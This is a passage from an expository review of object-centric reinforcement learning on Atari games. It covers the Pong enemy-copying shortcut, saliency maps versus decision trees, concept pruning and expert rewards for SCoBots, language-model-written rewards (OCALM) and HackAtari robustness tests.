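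The LazyEnemy result also complicates the claim that the agents ignore the ball. The pixel agent's score of −12.6 is very poor, but it corresponds to about eight points per match, clearly more than the one point that random play wins. The agent may still use the ball to some extent, or it may follow only the enemy and return the flat shots, which arrive at the height where the lazy enemy is standing. Recording whether the agent's paddle moves towards the ball or towards the stationary enemy would distinguish these explanations. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* adds that pixel agents choose counterintuitive actions against the lazier enemy, but gives no measurements.

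### An earlier case in a different version of Pong

Delfosse and colleagues describe the shortcut as previously unknown, which may be true of the Atari game. But Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, had already reported something very similar in a version of Pong they wrote for an interactive exhibit.

Neuwirth and Riley trained small pixel networks against two hand-written opponents. One always tracked the ball, as the Atari opponent does. The other, much like LazyEnemy, tracked the ball only when it was approaching and otherwise moved up or down at random. Agents trained against the constant tracker often won with 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations. Against the part-time tracker or a person, they did no better than random moves, though the paper gives no scores for this comparison. Neuwirth and Riley suggested that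 the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra cue to the ball's position, but they had no readable policy to check this against.

They also found that an agent trained against the part-time tracker from the start never scored more than 15 points, even after 10,000 iterations. They suspected that the ball, at 2 pixels across, was too hard to see without a paddle that revealed its position. When they enlarged it to 6 pixels, the agent outperformed all their other agents and could compete with a person. Pixel agents may therefore learn the shortcut partly because a paddle is much easier to see than a tiny ball. This can't be the only reason, because SCoBots receive the ball's coordinates directly and learned the shortcut anyway.

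Researchers can now run this kind of check without writing their own game. JAXtari, the suite of rewritten games by Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, includes a lazy enemy and a randomly moving one among its options for Pong.

### What the saliency maps had marked

Delfosse and colleagues drew saliency maps for pixel-based PPO and DQN agents, and the maps marked the ball and both paddles. This was consistent with sensible play, in which the agent tracks the ball, moves its own paddle to meet it, and watches the enemy in order to aim past it. After the agents' performance collapsed on NoEnemy, Delfosse and colleagues questioned whether such maps are faithful, meaning whether they reflect how the agent really decides, and whether they are detailed enough.

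The evidence supports the complaint about detail better than the one about faithfulness. The maps marked the enemy's paddle, and the agents did depend on it. Marking the ball may also have been correct, because an agent that copies the enemy can still use the ball, for example to tell whether a point is in progress. The maps probably showed accurately which pixels affected the output, but the explanation people would naturally infer from them was wrong.

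Two hypothetical agents illustrate the problem. The first follows the ball and uses the enemy only for aiming. The second copies the enemy's vertical position and uses the ball only to tell whether a point is in progress.

| Evidence | Agent that follows the ball | Agent that copies the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Marks the ball and both paddles | Marks the ball and both paddles |
| Decision tree | Positions the paddle by its distance to the ball | Positions the paddle by its distance to the enemy |
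| NoEnemy | Aims worse, and may fail because the input is unfamiliar | Misses most balls |
| LazyEnemy | Keeps returning the ball | Misses all but the flat shots |

Only the saliency map is the same for both agents. It marks objects, whereas the difference lies in which two objects the agent compares.

However, Delfosse and colleagues were comparing explanations of different agents with different inputs, since their maps came from pixel agents and their tree came from a SCoBot. The tree led them to suspect a shortcut in the SCoBot, and they extended the suspicion to pixel agents because those failed the same test. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on behaviour rather than on a reading of the pixel agents' policies, and two agents can fail the same test for different reasons. The result also doesn't apply to every pixel agent, since the ones that Derstroff and colleagues trained still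 scored 17 with the enemy hidden. Researchers can use a SCoBot's tree to decide what to look for in a pixel agent, but they need to test each pixel agent separately.

A saliency map could in principle have led to the same discovery. Someone who saw the bright spot on the enemy's paddle might have tried hiding the enemy and seen the agent fail. But the spot didn't look suspicious, because good players do watch their opponents. The tree made the right experiment much easier to think of, because it contained a relation that had no obvious place in a decision about where to meet the ball. In either case, researchers would still have needed the experiment to confirm the shortcut.

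### How well people understand game agents from explanations

The people who spotted the Pong shortcut had built the agent whose tree they were reading. It is unclear whether anyone else would have noticed it, or would have done better with a tree than with a saliency map. Several studies have tested how well people understand game-playing agents from saliency maps, with mixed results.

The most encouraging result for saliency maps came from a survey in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, a normal one and one that had learned to rely on "hint pixels", extra pixels that gave away good moves. The two played almost identically. When asked what the second agent was using, 67.7 per cent of the students said the ball. After they watched the same videos with saliency maps, the same percentage correctly said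 the hint pixels.

The saliency maps worked in Breakout because the hint pixels were separate from the game objects and had no part in normal play, so any highlight on them was suspicious. In Pong, the enemy's paddle is part of the game, so a map that highlights it looks like evidence of good play. Saliency maps are therefore better at exposing shortcuts that use something irrelevant than those that misuse a relevant object.

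After the matching task described earlier, Iyer and colleagues also tested how well people could predict what a Pac-Man agent would do in ten scenarios, and found object saliency maps and plain screenshots equally helpful. They note that an agent's decisions often happen to match what a person would do, so people credit it with human purposes. They suggest testing maps on scenes where a screenshot alone would mislead people. Pong with a lazy enemy would be a good test, because someone who sees only the screen would expect the agent to go to the ball.

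In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared saliency maps with reward bars, which show how much of each named type of reward an agent expects from an action. They showed 124 non-experts an agent playing a simple strategy game and scored how well they understood it. One group had saliency maps, one had reward bars, one had both, and a control group had neither. Only the group that had both did significantly better than the control group, which suggests that knowing where an agent is looking and knowing what it expects to gain are more useful together. But reward bars explain what an agent expects from its actions, whereas a SCoBot's tree shows which relations between objects lead to an action, so the result is only weak evidence about trees.

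*Explain Your Move* (2019) measured how many puzzles chess players solved with or without saliency maps, and how long they took. It concluded that its maps are easier for people to interpret than those of earlier methods. But the test measures whether a map helps people find a good move, which doesn't show that they understand how the agent chose it.

In the user study for *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), participants saw example saliency maps from Super Mario Bros., Enduro and Seaquest and answered yes or no to whether each map was reasonable and matched their own understanding. This measures whether an explanation is plausible, which is a poor guide to whether it is correct. The Pong maps marked the ball and both paddles, where a person would look, so nearly everyone would probably have answered yes.

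None of these studies gave people a tree, a set of rules or a list of relational concepts to compare with a saliency map. A direct comparison would need one agent with both kinds of explanation, such as a SCoBot whose network takes as input the positions of objects that a map can also highlight. One group would get the map and another the tree, and both would predict where the paddle goes when the enemy stops moving. The second group would need the complete tree, with its 30 or so tests, because showing them only the path with the suspicious test would largely find that test for them.

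## Correcting agents by pruning concepts and adding rewards

Knowing that a Pong agent copies the enemy's paddle is useful mainly if someone can make it stop. The Pong SCoBot's test correctly showed that its paddle was more than 8 pixels below the enemy's, but the agent was wrong to base its move on that. Because its concept values were already right, it can't be fixed the way a person fixed the model's answer in the earlier bird example, by correcting a wrong concept value.

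Delfosse and colleagues give a person two ways to intervene before training. Concept pruning removes concepts so that the agent cannot use them. An expert reward adds points for behaviour that the game's score does not encourage. A guided SCoBot is one trained with either or both.

### Four kinds of pruning

A person can prune at four places in the pipeline, and Pong offers an example of each:

| What the person removes | Example in Pong |
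|---|---|
| Objects or their properties | The two score displays, or the colour values of every object |
| Relation functions | The function that names an object's colour |
| Particular objects from a function's inputs | The enemy, so that the software no longer computes the vertical distance between player and enemy |
| Actions | FIRE, which has the same effect as doing nothing |

In their text, Delfosse and colleagues list LEFT and RIGHT among Pong's useless actions, but their table of what each game's agents kept includes both. The table is probably right, because in ALE's usual action set for Pong, RIGHT moves the paddle up and LEFT moves it down. A person can easily prune the wrong thing even in a game this simple.

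Which concepts are worth keeping depends on the game. Colour matters in MsPacman but not in Pong. The published tree for the guided Skiing agent tests the skier's orientation, the positions of the flags and the horizontal distance to them, so the agent kept these concepts. In Kangaroo, an unguided agent's tree tests whether a piece of fruit is less than 42 pixels from the left edge of the screen before choosing to punch a monkey. A person might want to prune the fruit because it has no obvious bearing on the punch, but fruit is worth points, and an agent that can't locate it will collect it only by accident.

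Pruning is also useful when the agent's behavior doesn't need correcting. Too many irrelevant concepts make the tree harder to read, and the network may fit noise in them during training.

Removing a single relation may do little to correct an agent. If a person removes the distance between player and enemy but leaves both heights in the concept vector, the network can still compute the distance. In the invented Pong frame, it would subtract the enemy's height of 85 from the player's 100. A tree can't subtract, but it can test the enemy's height directly. Removing the enemy from the object list prevents both. By the rough count used earlier, this shortens the Pong vector from 57 entries to 24, because more than half of the entries involved the enemy.

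### Training a new agent or editing the old one

Pruning comes before training, so correcting an agent means training a new one from scratch for another 20 million frames, without the pruned concepts.

Pruning concepts from an agent after training would not work. Hiding the enemy in NoEnemy removes it from a trained SCoBot's input, and this resulted in random play because the policy had learned to depend on the enemy. An agent that never receives the enemy as input has to learn from the ball instead.

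The alternative is to edit the finished tree. INTERPRETER, by Kohler and colleagues, outputs its policy as a program partly to allow this. In the Pong tree, a person could find the test "the player is more than 8 pixels below the enemy" and change "enemy" to "ball". This takes a minute and leaves the rest of the policy unchanged, so any change in play must come from the edit.

The edited tree may still play badly because the tree-learning algorithm chose the other thresholds to fit a policy that followed the enemy. The same shortcut may also appear in several of the 30 or so tests. Retraining adjusts everything to the new set of concepts, but the person can no longer rely on what they learned about the old agent. The new agent may have picked up a different shortcut, so someone has to read its tree again.

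### The Pong repair

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the Pong agent by removing the enemy from its object list and retraining it. The guided SCoBots could play both ordinary Pong and NoEnemy, the variant on which the unguided agents' performance had collapsed.

The pruning almost guarantees the NoEnemy result, since an agent that never receives the enemy's position gets the same input in both versions. The score on ordinary Pong is more informative, because pruning could have lowered it. Guided SCoBots averaged 17.5 points there and unguided ones 17.2, a difference well within the variation between runs. The agents therefore didn't need the enemy's position to play well, and had relied on it only because it was available.

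Pruning the enemy removes the legitimate uses of its position along with the shortcut, a drawback these scores don't show. A good human player watches the opponent and sends the ball where the opponent can't reach it, which the guided SCoBot can never learn to do. It loses little against the built-in opponent, because the enemy's height adds almost nothing to what the ball's height already provides, and steep shots beat this enemy wherever it is standing. Against a person, or an opponent that sometimes stays at one end of the court, it would miss easy points.

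### Rewards built from concepts

Pruning can't help when the agent uses sensible concepts to do something its designers didn't want. In that case the trouble is usually the game's reward, and Delfosse and colleagues let a person add to it:

$$R^{\text{exp}}(\Gamma_t) = \sum_{g_t \in \Gamma_t} \alpha_{g_t} \cdot g_t$$

Each $g_t$ is the value of one concept in the current frame, and $\alpha_{g_t}$ is a number the person chooses. A positive number rewards the agent in proportion to the concept's value, a negative number penalises it, and zero leaves the concept out. The software adds the sum to the game's reward at every training step. After training, the agent plays without this added reward.

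In the invented Pong frame from earlier, the ball is 14 pixels above the centre of the paddle. If a person sets the reward coefficient for the absolute distance to −0.01, the agent loses 0.14 in this frame and would lose 0.13 if the paddle were one pixel closer. The concept has to be the absolute distance because, with the signed value of −14, the same coefficient would produce a bonus whenever the ball was above the paddle, and the agent would learn to stay at the bottom of the court.

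The size of the coefficient also matters. A point in Pong is worth 1, but an agent that stayed 14 pixels from the ball for 60 steps would lose 8.4, so staying close to the ball would affect its total reward far more than winning the point. This is a reasonable way to learn Pong, but it would work badly in a game where the player sometimes has to move away.

### Kangaroo: a reward for climbing

In Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns more points than climbing to the captive baby kangaroo (the joey), so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight, much like the baselines in the NEXUS experiments. The reward is ill-defined because an agent that maximises it still fails to do what the game's manual describes.

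Delfosse and colleagues describe their remedy as a reward for progress towards the joey. Their code never refers to the joey, however. It works out which floor the player is on, numbering the floors from 0 at the top to 3 at the bottom, and then calculates

$$R^{\text{exp}} = \begin{cases} \Delta x - \Delta y/5 & \text{on floors 1 and 3} \\ -\Delta x - \Delta y/5 & \text{on floors 0 and 2} \end{cases}$$

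where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the player's movement since the previous step. Since y increases downwards, climbing makes $\Delta y$ negative and the reward positive. On the bottom floor, a step of 4 pixels to the right earns 4 and a step back to the left loses 4, so running back and forth gains nothing. Climbing 5 pixels earns 1. On the next floor up, the agent earns points by going left.

The reward therefore encodes the route: right, up, left, up, right, up, left. The agent still had to learn how to jump, use ladders and survive the monkeys, but it did not have to discover where to go. The code also extends the weighted-sum formula slightly by changing the sign of the coefficient for horizontal movement from floor to floor.

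With this guidance, SCoBots completed the level. They averaged 4,050 points, compared with 2,777 for unguided SCoBots and 790 for pixel agents. Their scores also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 218, compared with 1,332 for unguided SCoBots. Level completion is the better measure here because points had misled the agents.

### Skiing: a reward that went wrong

Skiing has a different problem, which researchers call credit assignment. The agent receives a time penalty of between 3 and 7 at every step, and a large reward only at the end of the run, based on how many gates it has skied through. By then it has made hundreds of moves and can't tell which of them earned the reward, whereas a person who knows what ski gates are for can tell easily.

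Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward for getting closer to the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to ski to the gate and stop between the flags. Stopping fits this reward, because skiing on would increase the distance to both flags. They then added a reward for downhill speed, which is zero when the agent stands still. With both rewards, the agent skied the course.

(The printed formulas for Skiing and Pong lack a minus sign. Taken literally, the Pong formula would reward the agent for being far from the ball in one direction, and one of the two versions given for Skiing would reward it for moving away from the flags. The surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

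Guided SCoBots averaged −6,530 in Skiing, where higher is better. Unguided SCoBots and pixel agents both averaged −23,004, which is worse than the −17,098 of random play. Delfosse and colleagues write that the guided agents reach human scores, but the human reference is −4,336, so on the human-normalised scale they reach

$$100 \times \frac{-6530 - (-17098)}{-4336 - (-17098)} \approx 83 \text{ per cent}$$

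This is still by far the largest improvement from guidance in any of the nine games.

The first attempt at the reward matters as much as the final score. Its writers knew the game, had named concepts to work with and needed only a short formula, but their reward still taught the wrong behaviour. They noticed because the agent stopped between two flags, which was obvious to anyone watching. A reward that made the agent slightly too cautious near the gates would be much harder to catch, since nobody would know how much caution is right.

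### Pong: the wait for a first point

The third case concerns sparse rewards, which arrive so seldom that an untrained agent has little to learn from. To win a point in Pong, the agent has to hit the ball with the edge of its paddle, because the enemy easily returns flat shots. Delfosse and colleagues estimate how long this takes an agent that moves at random:

1. A steep shot requires the ball to hit one of the 3 pixels at either end of the paddle, which makes 6 pixels in total.
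2. The paddle's vertical position can vary over 156 pixels, from 34 to 190, so the chance of a steep shot is about 6/156, or 3.8 per cent.
3. The enemy still returns about 22 per cent of these shots, which leaves a chance of 0.038 × 0.78, or about 3 per cent, of winning the point.
4. With a 3 per cent chance on each try, the agent needs 1/0.03 tries on average, or about 33.
5. Each try takes about 60 steps.

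Multiplying 33.3 by 60 gives 2,000 steps, although the paper states about 2,200. In the paper's experiment, a random agent needed 2,230 steps on average, which would correspond to about 37 tries. The estimate of 2,000 is within about 10 per cent of that average, which is quite good for a crude model that treats every paddle position as equally likely.

Delfosse and colleagues penalised the vertical distance between paddle and ball. With this penalty, an agent at the start of its training hit a winning shot about every 820 steps, 2.7 times as often as without it. An agent that stays near the ball hits it more often, and some of those hits are off the edge of the paddle.

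Rewards in Pong are only mildly sparse. The agent loses a point every time it misses, so it gets plenty of negative feedback before it first scores, and pixel agents learn the game well without any help. The experiment shows that an expert reward speeds up early learning, but it doesn't establish that the method would let an agent learn a game where rewards almost never come.

The same reward may also be a gentler way to remove the shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues observe that agents trained with it do not rely on the enemy, although they give no scores for this. Their observation is plausible because an agent that copies the enemy is typically about 4 pixels away from the ball's height. An error of that size barely affects the game's own reward, but a distance penalty lowers the agent's reward at every step. The agent could also keep the enemy in its input and learn to aim past it. But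 the reward only discourages the shortcut, whereas pruning makes it impossible, so somebody would have to test the trained agent against a lazy enemy before relying on it.

### Separating the effects of guidance

These results show that guided SCoBots behave better than unguided ones in several games, but it is harder to tell which part of the guidance caused the improvement. In Kangaroo and Skiing, the guided agents received both pruned concepts and extra rewards, and the published comparison does not separate their effects. The cause is clearest in Pong, where Delfosse and colleagues describe the repair as pruning alone.

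The comparison with pixel agents is even less fair. In Skiing, the pixel agent had to learn what gates are for from a delayed reward, while the guided SCoBot earned points for approaching them. Some of the gap between −23,004 and −6,530 must come from that extra reward, and the gap would shrink if the pixel agent received it too. This would have been easy to test, because OCAtari supplies an object list alongside the picture, and the software can calculate the reward from it without showing the list to the agent.

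Researchers can also correct a shortcut without a bottleneck. They can change the training games, which worked for CoinRun and for the pixel agents that trained against the lazy enemy, or mask objects in a pixel agent's image. A SCoBot lets them remove the concept behind the shortcut directly once they have identified it, so they don't have to invent a training game that breaks the correlation.

### When pruning costs score

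In Boxing, unguided SCoBots averaged 97.1 points and guided ones 69.0. The difference is larger than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 2.2 and 10.9), and it puts the guided agents well below the pixel agents, which averaged 90.3. The most likely explanation is that pruning removed something the agents had been using well. If so, Delfosse and colleagues misjudged what the game requires, even though they knew the game and had built the system.

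Tennis may be a smaller example. Unguided SCoBots averaged 2.4, while guided ones scored exactly 0.0 in every run, which looks more like avoiding defeat than trying to win. But guidance more than doubled the Seaquest score, and it made little difference in most of the remaining games.

Boxing also shows how much pruning depends on understanding the game. Removing the enemy repaired the Pong agent, but in Boxing the enemy is the player's target, and an agent without it would be punching at random. The concept vector doesn't mark which enemy is a distraction and which is a target, so a person has to supply that knowledge. In these experiments, that person was always one of the researchers. They pruned the concepts they considered unimportant and call the expert feedback "simulated", so it remains open how well an outsider would do. Almost anybody could say that the ball matters more than the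 opponent's paddle in Pong, but in a task that people understand poorly, the expert may be no better than the agent at identifying the spurious concept.

### Rewards written by a language model

If writing rewards takes expertise, a language model might supply some of it. Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *OCALM*, tried this with GPT-4-turbo on four Atari games. The language model received a few sentences describing the game and the Python classes that OCAtari uses for its objects, with the score display left out. It then worked in three steps:

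1. It wrote functions for relations that might matter, such as whether two objects have collided.
2. It wrote a reward function that could use those relations.
3. It rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 1.

For Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the resulting function gives 1 for reaching the top of the screen, a small reward for progress towards it and −1 for hitting a car. A PPO agent then trained on this reward alone, without the game's score. Delfosse and colleagues' expert rewards, by contrast, only supplement the score.

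The agents in this experiment were ordinary pixel agents, which makes it a useful complement to the SCoBot results. They trained for 10 million frames with three random seeds. The scores below are the game's own, which Kaufmann and colleagues used only for evaluation:

| Game | Trained on the game's score | Trained on OCALM's reward | OCALM without the relations step | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
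| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 | −20.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 | 68 |
| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 | −17,098 |

In Freeway and Pong, the agents trained on the language model's reward did nearly as well as those trained on the real score. In Seaquest they scored about 60 per cent as much, which the paper generously calls competitive. In Skiing both groups did worse than random play. One of the functions the language model wrote for Skiing checks whether the skier has passed through a gate, but that was evidently not enough. Delfosse and colleagues' guided agents did far better with two short reward terms that a person had adjusted after watching the first attempt fail.

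The third column gives scores for a version in which the language model wrote the reward directly, without first listing relations. This version did worse in every game. The paper's text describes the two versions as equivalent in Pong, but its table shows scores of 16.4 with relations and −15.8 without. The simpler version also skipped the rescaling step, so the relations may not account for the whole difference. In Freeway, it failed because a bug kept the function from identifying the chicken that the player controls, so the agent had nothing useful to learn from.

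Since the reward is a page of commented code, a person can look for such mistakes before starting hours of training. Even the working Freeway function sets the height of the screen to 160 pixels, which is the width of an Atari screen (the height is 210). The agents still learned to cross the road, but a reader who knows the console would spot the error. Other faults are harder to find by reading. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the right balance between rewards depends on how often each event occurs, and the language model may lack this information. A penalty that applies once a game looks much the same in the code as one that applies at every step. Earlier systems for robot control, such as EUREKA and Text2Reward, deal with this by training an agent, reporting the results and having the language model revise its reward, which takes more computing.

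OCALM also separates expert rewards from pruning, which guided SCoBots combine. A pixel agent can learn from a reward written in terms of objects, so expert rewards require an object extractor but no bottleneck. Pruning does require a bottleneck, because it removes concepts from an explicit list. A readable reward does not make the policy readable, however. The CoinRun agent learned its shortcut even though its reward was correct. A pixel agent trained on a sensible reward for Pong could still follow the enemy's paddle, and reading the reward would not reveal this.

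### Choosing concepts automatically

Pruning still depends on people. Delfosse and colleagues suggest several ways to automate the choice of relations and the objects they apply to, including evolutionary algorithms, language models and guidance from a trained pixel agent, but tested none of them. A master's thesis from Darmstadt (Roessler, 2025) addresses the related problem that relations such as "nearby" mean different things in different games. Its agents learn these meanings by interacting with the game instead of relying on an expert to define them. A language model provides some additional supervision and supplements sparse rewards. The thesis tests this approach on Kangaroo and Seaquest. The approach could reduce the work of defining concepts, but choosing which concepts to prune is a separate task.

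Automatically removing concepts one at a time, and keeping each cut that leaves the score unchanged, could easily make things worse in Pong. The ball and the enemy's paddle are almost interchangeable as cues for where to move, so this method might remove the ball's height because the agent still wins without it, leaving the enemy as the only cue. Guidance from a trained pixel agent has a similar weakness, since a pixel agent that follows the enemy would favor keeping the enemy as a cue.

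An automatic method needs information that the training games don't contain. One source is a modified game in which the two cues disagree, such as LazyEnemy, where removing the ball would immediately lower the score. Another is general knowledge of the game. A language model trained on text about Pong could probably identify the ball as more important than the opponent's paddle, but it would be relying on descriptions of how people play, and a less familiar task might have no reliable descriptions.

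## Tests on modified games: do object-based agents avoid shortcuts?

Pong with a lazy enemy is one of many altered games in HackAtari, a suite that researchers use to check whether agents have learned what a game is about. Two studies from 2025 used the suite to compare pixel agents with agents that receive objects. If object-based agents are less prone to shortcuts in general, they should keep more of their score than pixel agents when the game changes.

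### How HackAtari changes a game

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so HackAtari changes the games by overwriting values in the console's 128 bytes of memory during play. It relies on the same knowledge of those bytes that OCAtari uses to find objects. In Freeway, for example, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Bytes 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and setting them all to the same number makes the cars drive side by side at one speed.

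Some changes, such as keeping an enemy switched off, require writing to the game's memory at every step. Others, such as loading a different maze in MsPacman, are made once, when the game restarts. A third kind changes only the reward, for instance by giving less for punching monkeys in Kangaroo and more for reaching the joey.

Delfosse and colleagues released 50 variations on 16 games with the first HackAtari paper in 2024. By 2025, the suite had more than 224 variations on over 33 games. Overwriting memory works well for switching things off or holding them still, but much less well for adding new rules, so most of the variations make a game easier or only change how it looks.

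### Why easier games are the better test

When an agent fails at a harder version of its game, it may have learned a shortcut, or the new version may be too hard. Testing on an easier version mostly rules out the second explanation. In one variation of Freeway, the cars stand still, so the chicken only has to walk across the road. The NoDanger version of Kangaroo has no monkeys or falling coconuts, so the player can climb safely to the joey. An agent that had learned to cross roads or climb ladders should do at least as well in these versions as in the original games.

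Researchers need to test modified games on people to check whether a change makes the game easier. One of the 2024 variations removes one of the player's two arms in Boxing, and the few people who tried it dropped from 0.6 points to −12.8. A pixel agent that does badly on this variation may be struggling with the added difficulty rather than relying on a shortcut.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* measures the effect of a variation as

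$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{\left|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}\right|}$$

where $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the score of random play, each in the modified and the original game. In Freeway, a PPO agent averages 31 crossings in the original and 7.6 with the cars stopped, while random play gets 0 and 0.5. The change is (7.1 − 31)/31, or −77 per cent. A result of −100 per cent means that the agent has become no better than random.

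Subtracting the random-play score matters because some variations change what points are worth. In the modified version of Asterix, random play scores 2,063 points instead of 219, so an agent could score far more there without playing any better.

### People improved and pixel agents collapsed

The study tested six kinds of pixel agent: PPO, DQN, three relatives of DQN, and IMPALA, a 2018 method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. It used 17 games with one to four variations each, for 32 variations in total (the text gives 30, but the appendix lists 32 by name). Each agent trained only on the original game, usually for 200 million frames, and then played 30 episodes of every version across three random seeds.

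The researchers also recruited people online to play 15 of the games. The paper gives their number as 128, 134 and 160 in different places, or roughly nine per game. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a modified version for 15 minutes, with a bonus for high scores. The agents easily beat these ordinary players in most of the original games.

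The table shows ten of the 15 games. Each cell gives the score in the original game and then in the modified one.

| Game | Change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Cars stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
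| Riverraid | Shooting restricted | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Pong | Lazy enemy | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball redder | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| BankHeist | Two police cars in pursuit | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| MsPacman | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

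People improved in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a wide margin. All the pixel agents scored lower over the whole set of variations. IMPALA held up best, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

Breakout may be the oddest result in the table. The PPO agent's score fell from 391 points to 4 when the paddle was slightly redder, a change a person would hardly notice. Pixel agents receive grey frames, so the new color changes the paddle's brightness in the network's input to an unfamiliar value.

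The different maze in MsPacman is not a simplification by the study's own standard, because people also scored lower on it. The researchers suggest that the players were tired or had memorised a safe route through the first maze. After correction for random play, people's scores fell by about 37 per cent and the PPO agent's by 98 per cent. The gap is still large, but this row is weaker evidence about shortcuts than the others.

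Agents' scores did not fall in every game. In StarGunner, a shooting game, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 when the enemy flyers were held still.

### What a failure in an easier game proves

The study presents these drops as evidence that the agents relied on shortcuts. That seems right for some of the games, but an agent can score low in an easier game for other reasons.

The clearest case is Kangaroo, where pixel agents that score by punching monkeys lose their main source of points when the monkeys are removed. In the first HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents from scratch on the modified games as a control.

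| Game | Change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on modified | Trained and tested on modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong | No barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |
| MsPacman | Different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Freeway | All cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Boxing | One arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |

In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, agents trained without any danger also scored 0. They never happened to reach the reward at the top, so they didn't learn to climb. Expert rewards address this problem, which has little to do with relying on the wrong cue. In the other three games, agents trained on the modified version learned it quite well, so the change was manageable and the original policy was too specific to work on it.

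The comparison with people is also less even than it looks. People had 15 minutes with the modified game and could work out what had changed, whereas the agents' weights were frozen. This matters most in Riverraid, where the modified version awards points for dodging enemies and lets the jet fire only at obstacles it can't avoid. A person notices within a minute or two that dodging earns points, but a frozen agent can't learn this. People also always played the modified version last, after up to half an hour of practice. That practice may explain some of the smaller gains, though it can hardly explain a fivefold increase in Kangaroo.

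The Freeway results are better evidence of a shortcut. The suite has two versions of the game with stopped cars, one of which parks them at the edge of the screen. C51, a relative of DQN, made 34 crossings with the cars at the edge and none in the other version. IMPALA made 11 with the cars at the edge and 35 in the other version. An agent that had learned to walk whenever no car is coming would cross freely in both, so these agents must depend on some pattern in where the cars are or how they move, but the scores aren't enough to identify it.

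### SCoBots lost the least

The study then ran the same tests on PPO agents that receive objects. They included a neural network that gets OCAtari's object list directly, agents that see a picture containing only the objects, and SCoBots. SCoBots lost the least overall of any agent in the study, about 20 per cent of their human-normalised score. They lost less than 30 per cent in nine of the 15 games.

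The object-based agents generally coped well with colour changes but badly with gameplay changes. In most games where objects behaved differently, all the agents lost a large share of their score, and they all scored 0 in Kangaroo without its dangers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* concludes that working with objects helps but is not enough alone.

Even the agents' resistance to colour changes depends a lot on how they get their objects. With OCAtari's RAM method, a redder paddle produces the same coordinates, whereas the colour-based vision method would probably fail to detect it. The result therefore shows that colour doesn't affect a policy over positions when something else has already located the objects, which is true almost by definition.

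A small percentage loss also doesn't necessarily mean a high score. IMPALA lost a larger share of its score on the modified games than the SCoBots did, but its average stayed above the human reference. It is unclear why IMPALA does so well. The paper credits IMPALA's network in one place and its training method in another. Knowing whether the PPO agents used the same type of network would help separate these explanations, but the paper contradicts itself on this.

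### OCCAM: a picture with everything but the objects removed

Some of the object-based agents in that study came from Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. Their method, OCCAM, uses an object extractor to draw a box around each object, then blacks out everything outside the boxes. The masked image goes into an ordinary convolutional network, the type that pixel agents use, which applies small filters to one patch of the image at a time.

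OCCAM comes in four versions, which differ in how much they leave inside the boxes:

- Object masks keep each object as it looks on the screen.
- Binary masks fill every box with white, so only position and size remain.
- Class masks fill each box with a shade that stands for the object's class.
- Planes give each class its own layer of white boxes.

The planes resemble Li and colleagues' object channels, but without the original picture.

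Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on 12 games for 40 million frames with each kind of mask. For comparison, they also trained pixel agents and agents that receive an object vector, OCAtari's list of properties from the last two frames. All of these agents scored a perfect 21 in ordinary Pong, then played against the lazy enemy without further training. The last column shows results for the same test with a common form of added noise, where the emulator ignores a quarter of the agent's choices at random and repeats its previous action instead.

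| Input | Lazy enemy | Lazy enemy, with repeated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | −4.4 | −7.1 |
| Object masks | 20.0 | 12.1 |
| Binary masks | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Class masks | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| Planes | 12.4 | 16.9 |
| Object vector | −21.0 | −19.3 |

With the enemy hidden, all four masked agents still scored 21, while the agent with the object vector scored −20.9. So the agents with the most explicit information about objects failed completely in both tests, but those that saw the same objects in a picture mostly kept winning.

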